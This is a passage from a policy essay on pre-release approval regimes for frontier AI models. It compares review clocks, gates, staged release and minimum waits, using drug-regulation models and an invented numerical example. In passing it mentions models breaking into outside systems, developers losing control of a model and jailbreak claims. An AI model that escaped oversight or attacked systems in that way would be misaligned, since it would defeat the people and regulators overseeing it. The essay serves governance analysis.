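Here δA is the discounted benefit of approval, S is the remaining uncertainty about the drug, and σ is the noise in the trial results. F″ is larger when new evidence is more likely to change the decision. The second term is the value of waiting, and it shrinks as the regulator learns. Some drugs never reach the approval point, so they stay off the market even though the regulator in the model never formally refuses anything.

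A simpler version of this reasoning applies to the invented AI model. The chance of finding a danger each day is 5% of the remaining risk. Another day of testing is worthwhile if that chance times the harm avoided exceeds the value of a day's use. If the harm from releasing a dangerous model equals the value of 2,000 days of use, testing should stop when the risk reaches 1%, on day 48.

With half the testers, each day of testing finds half as much, so further testing stops being worth the delay once the risk falls to 2%, on day 68. A gate with a fixed 1% standard would hold the model until day 96, which is too long by this measure, and a 30-day clock would release it much too early. The shortage of testers adds 20 days of delay and extra risk equivalent to losing another 20 days of use. Congress could compare that loss with the cost of hiring more testers.

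Carpenter and Grimmer (2007), in *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization*, added a deadline to this kind of model by giving the regulator a bonus for approving a product in time. Approvals then peak just before the deadline and stop immediately after it, and wrongful approvals become more likely as the bonus grows. Errors also become more likely when bad news comes as rare, sudden events instead of a gradual trend. AI testers may face such evidence, since Anthropic found only a handful of real break-ins among its many cybersecurity test records.

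The bonus in their model rewards only approval, whereas the FDA also meets its goal by rejecting a drug on time. They also leave out queues, and they acknowledge that faster approval of good products can outweigh the added errors.

### Where drug-style approval fits poorly

The worked example assumes that officials know the 10% and the 5%, but nobody knows the equivalent figures for AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, consider this perhaps the most important obstacle to copying drug regulation.

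They define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the next step. It works for drugs because the product is a particular molecule, its maker is known, and a company can hardly hide a clinical trial or the sale of a new medicine. Doctors also know which harms to look for. Liver damage, for example, is common enough in trials for statisticians to estimate its probability.

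Catastrophic AI risks have no such record. Testers who try to make a model misbehave tend to try what people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest rule because somebody can imagine the end of the world.

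Enforcement is the other main obstacle. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks report hundreds of figures every quarter. AI developers disclose much less, and a regulator may not know that a test took place or whether a company changed the model afterwards.

Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible. The part of drug approval most worth keeping seems to be the regulator's power to refuse approval based on test results. A drug company tests carefully because it can't sell the drug without the results, and it also has reason to behave well because it will need approval for its next drug. AI developers release new models much more often, so a regulator who controlled the next release would have considerable influence over them.

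Carpenter and Ezell also suggest learning from lighter rules first, such as incident reporting. American drug law developed in this way. The 1906 act let the government act only against drugs already on sale, and review before sale came in the 1930s. Carpenter (2024), in the preliminary essay *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which makes early experiments more useful. Carpenter and Ezell accept that this approach has a weakness, since the worst harms might be hard to recover from. A regulator that learned mainly from accidents could therefore act too late to prevent them.

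### Few developers and crowded months

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that only five to ten American companies build frontier models. Such a small group is easier to supervise than an industry with many companies, because evaluators can get to know each company's systems and officials can tell who ought to be submitting models.

A small number of companies can still overwhelm the evaluators if they submit their models together. In November 2026, Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out about a week apart. The government's testing body is CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

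The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, as outside assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is mainly meant to provide a check on the NSA director, who both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It could also provide extra testers in a busy month, though the federation acknowledges that another assessor adds time and cost.

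Carpenter's 2004 model suggests that companies that have submitted more products get faster approvals, even if their safety reputation is somewhat below average, because the regulator has less left to learn about them. Delay also hurts small companies more, since large ones have other income. Both advantages arise without lobbying or favouritism. Under an AI gate, they would probably go to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a start-up with an equally safe model could wait longer for approval.

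### Rivals' launches

Patents protect a new drug for years, so a few months' delay rarely lets a rival sell the same product first. AI companies have much shorter leads. If a developer is three months ahead, a 48-day review uses up about half its lead, unless its rivals have to wait too.

A company may therefore accept a wait that applies to everyone but fight a longer one that applies only to itself. Its rivals gain from any delay that affects only that company, so they have an incentive to raise doubts about the safety of its models. A warning from another company, like the jailbreak claim against Anthropic's models, may be correct, but an evaluator needs to reproduce the problem before extending a review.

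### A product that keeps changing

A pill stays the same after approval, but companies and their customers keep altering AI models. Further training can change how a model behaves, and so can the software around it. Carpenter and Ezell see this as part of a basic problem of deciding what counts as a new product. That decision determines whether a review clock restarts. If every change restarts it, the review may never end, and if none does, the company can submit one model and release another.

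Even an unaltered model can become more capable if the company gives it more time to work on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, which did better on many tasks the longer it had to think. A much smaller version beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. A review would therefore have to specify the thinking time and tools the testers used, and treat a large increase in either as a change to the product.

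*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends keeping any legal definition of a frontier model easy to change, because the computing power used in the first stage of training, lawmakers' early measure, has proved a poor guide. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on a company's spending on AI research, which is harder to adjust than the size of one model.

Changing a government rule can take much longer than changing a model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) sets out the usual steps for a significant federal rule. The White House can take up to 90 days to review the draft, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take up to eight months, not counting the drafting. Congress could exempt an AI agency from some of them. Without an exemption, a condition written for one generation of models may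 not take effect until the next.

### What a company can take back

In Carpenter's terms, waiting is worth more for open weights, which nobody can recall, than for a hosted model, which the company can switch off. A company can therefore reasonably release a hosted model with more remaining uncertainty, as long as somebody monitors its use and has the power to withdraw the model. Mark and Scher treat training, publishing the weights and offering access over the internet as separate activities to regulate, so a law could set a different standard for each.

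### Use before release

A failed drug usually goes unused and harms nobody. An AI model can do damage before its release, because staff may use it internally, developers may lose control of it, or thieves may steal it. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run as well as before release.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how such a rule could develop. At first, companies would have to notify the government of planned training runs. Later, they would have to submit a risk assessment before starting, and eventually they might have to wait for approval. Large runs take a lot of planning, so officials could do some of the review while the company prepares. The evidence would be weaker than test results, because the model wouldn't exist yet.

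Any review that begins when a company plans a model's launch comes too late to cover internal use. It also gives the company more reason to keep its strongest model in-house, where the model can speed up research without review.

### Four mixed designs

Most practical proposals would combine a clock with a gate. The table shows results for the invented model under four combinations and, for comparison, the two simple designs. This assumes testers find nothing and the reviewer approves the model as soon as it meets the standard and any minimum wait has ended. Each percentage is the risk on the day shown.

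| Design | Testers at full strength | Half the testers |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day clock, then release | Day 30, 2.4% | Day 30, 5.0% |
| Gate at 1% | Day 48, 1% | Day 96, 1% |
| 1% standard, refusal after 60 days | Day 48, 1% | Refused on day 60, at 2.4% |
| 1% standard, 30 days plus one 30-day extension, then release | Day 48, 1% | Day 60, 2.4% |
| Limited release at 5%, public release at 1% | Day 15, then day 48 | Day 30, then day 96 |
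| 1% standard and a 60-day minimum wait | Day 60, 0.55% | Day 96, 1% |

If a model is refused approval when the review clock runs out, the developer loses from delay, so it has strong reason to hand over its evidence early and to support a larger budget for testers. Delay benefits its rivals and may also benefit a cautious reviewer, who can avoid blame by letting the time run out.

When testers are overloaded, the deadline causes good models to be refused. If the evidence from the first round carries over, the developer can apply again and pass on day 96, just as it would under the gate. If testers have to start over, the model fails every 60-day round until they are back at full strength. Refused models also return to the queue and lengthen it.

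Officials could also easily use silence to punish a company they dislike. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the testing body had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Requiring written reasons for every refusal would reduce this danger, but the reviewer would then have to finish enough of the review to write them.

American courts may not accept a rule that treats silence as refusal. Mark and Scher expect that courts could regard a licence for AI models as a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it happens. The government would then need clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and would have to justify each refusal itself. A gate with no deadline could fail the promptness requirement. The government would not need these safeguards if courts decided that the rules were unrelated to the content of a model's output.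 The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software counts as speech.

**A clock with one justified extension.** The reviewer can extend the review once by a fixed period after stating what evidence is missing, and the company can release the model when that period ends. In the example, 60 days with half the testers provide as much evidence as 30 days with all of them, but if the shortage of testers lasts, every model would reach the public at a risk of 2.4%.

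A developer with a doubtful model gains by answering the testers slowly, because the model is released if the review runs out of time. The clock should therefore start only when the testers have full access, and stop while they wait for the developer to answer. The reviewer can abuse the extension too. Even with the review at full strength, no model in the example meets the 1% standard by day 30, so the reviewer would always have a reason to extend, and companies would soon plan for 60 days.

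In a staged release with conditions at each stage, the developer first offers the model to a small group and needs better evidence before each expansion. The 5% standard for the first stage assumes that a dangerous model could do a fifth as much harm with a few vetted users as it could after full release. That is reasonable for a model that helps criminals, if the vetting works. The assumption is less reasonable for a model that breaks into outside systems by itself, because it might do as much damage with ten users as with a million.

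Staging works fairly well under overload. With half the testers, the partners still have the model by day 30, although the public waits until day 96. Staging also handles the blind spot best. If one dangerous model in five passes every test, the risk falls to 5% after about three weeks but never to 1%. Records of the partners' ordinary work can then provide evidence that tests can't.

The partners gain from a long first stage because they have a strong model that their competitors lack. The developer may not hurry either if its largest customers are already paying. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government to publish criteria for choosing the partners.

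Experience with drugs shows that conditions become weak once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. AI developers would probably keep more of their commitments if each expansion of access depended on completing the previous stage's work, but after public release there is no further expansion to withhold.

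With **a minimum wait plus conditions**, the developer can't release the model before day 60, however quickly the model meets the standard. The developer therefore gains nothing by squeezing the tests into a week, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o. The testers could lose up to a fifth of their capacity without any model having to wait longer than the minimum.

Beyond that point, the design works like an ordinary gate, and the wait grows with the queue. Rivals gain from the extra delay, although the minimum favors none of the companies that must observe it. The minimum mainly burdens the safest models, which in the example wait 12 days longer than the evidence requires.

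### Hosted, open and internal models

For hosted models, staged release seems the best fit, with a deadline and one extension for the reviewer at each stage. If the reviewer misses the deadline for the first, limited stage, the company could go ahead, because officials can still stop the expansion and the company can switch the model off. Approval by default is much harder to justify for the public release. The reviewer should still have to decide by a known date and give reasons that a court can check, but missing that date should not count as approval.

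This leaves a gap when the reviewer is late. A judge could order a decision, as under the environmental review law, but that takes time, and an agency rushed into a decision may refuse approval. An automatic penalty, such as the loss of part of its fees, would put some pressure on the agency without releasing the model. Neither works if the agency has too few testers, so the law would have to tie the agency's funding to the number of models it receives.

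Open-weight models need a gate with no automatic release and a stricter standard, because publishing the weights skips every later stage. A developer could still offer the same model as a hosted service first and use that experience as evidence. Such a gate would slow the open developers that the White House framework exempts, and it would do little about models that foreign companies publish. The case for it is therefore strongest when a model is well ahead of anything already available to download.

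A minimum wait plus conditions has the clearest advantage for internal use. There is no launch for officials to delay and no outside customer to report problems, so a deadline for the reviewer would achieve little. The wait gives the company's safety staff time to examine a new model before it helps to build the next one. The wait would begin when training finished, and evaluators inside the company would have to confirm that it had, because otherwise the people who want to use the model would decide.
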